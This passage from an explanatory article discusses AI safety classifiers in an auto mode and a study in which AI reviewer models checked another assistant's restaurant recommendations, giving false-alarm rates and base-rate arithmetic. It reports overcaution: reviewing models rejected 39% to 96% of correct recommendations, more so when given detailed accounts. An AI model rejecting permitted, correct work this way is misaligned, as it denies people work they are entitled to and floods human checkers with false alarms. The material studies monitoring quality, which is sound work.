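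Even careful users can only limit how many of the dangerous commands flagged by the classifier they let through. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions in auto mode, such as sending secrets to an outside server, even if the user asks for them. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. For users who stay in auto mode, r and v no longer matter for these actions and the catch is H, but these users also can't override a false block.

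### AI reviewers that reject too much

Limiting the checker to flagged cases helps only if the detector lets most safe cases through. Some AI models fail to do this when they review another model's work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 19 tasks in which an AI assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. Half of the recommendations were correct, and half broke one requirement. The reviewing model saw customer reviews, including one that revealed the error if there was one, and had to accept or reject the recommendation.

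The reviewing models caught between 99% and 100% of the errors. But they also rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when they saw only the recommendation and the reviews, and 60% when the recommendation came with a confident, detailed account of how the assistant had supposedly checked it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the account led to more rejections because it contained more claims to verify.

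The customer reviews didn't identify the restaurant they described, and this was the stated reason for about 60% of the false rejections. Labeling the reviews removed that complaint and reduced false rejections, but in the three models below, false rejections still rose as the account became more detailed.

| Model | False alarm rate, no account | False alarm rate, most detailed account | False alarm rate, most detailed account and labeled reviews |
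|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-next-80b | 58% | 96% | 65% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 30% |

The other two models, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, had lower false alarm rates with unlabeled reviews, between 22% and 37%, and the account made little difference to those rates. Anthropic has since released newer Opus models. The nearly perfect hit rates may also be specific to these tasks, because the model had the evidence for every error.

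When half of the recommendations are wrong, even a false alarm rate of 60% gives a PPV of about 63%. If only 1% were wrong, the PPV would be 1.7%, and a person checking the rejections would have to review about 600 of every 1,000 recommendations. With Qwen's false alarm rate of 96%, they would have to review about 960, and dangerous recommendations would be almost as rare among those as among all 1,000.

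The base rate of errors also affects whether the extra rejections are worthwhile. Chen and colleagues calculate that moving from no account to a detailed one is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. That figure assumes half of the work is wrong. If 1% were wrong, there would be far fewer errors to catch and nearly twice as much correct work to reject, so a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

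If a model's confidence were informative, a person could still manage a large number of rejections by starting with those the model was surest about. Gemma's confidence averaged 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9. Ranking the rejections would require confidence to differ between wrong and correct rejections, which these averages don't compare. But if Qwen is about equally confident in all its decisions, a person with time to check only some of its rejections would have to choose them more or less at random.
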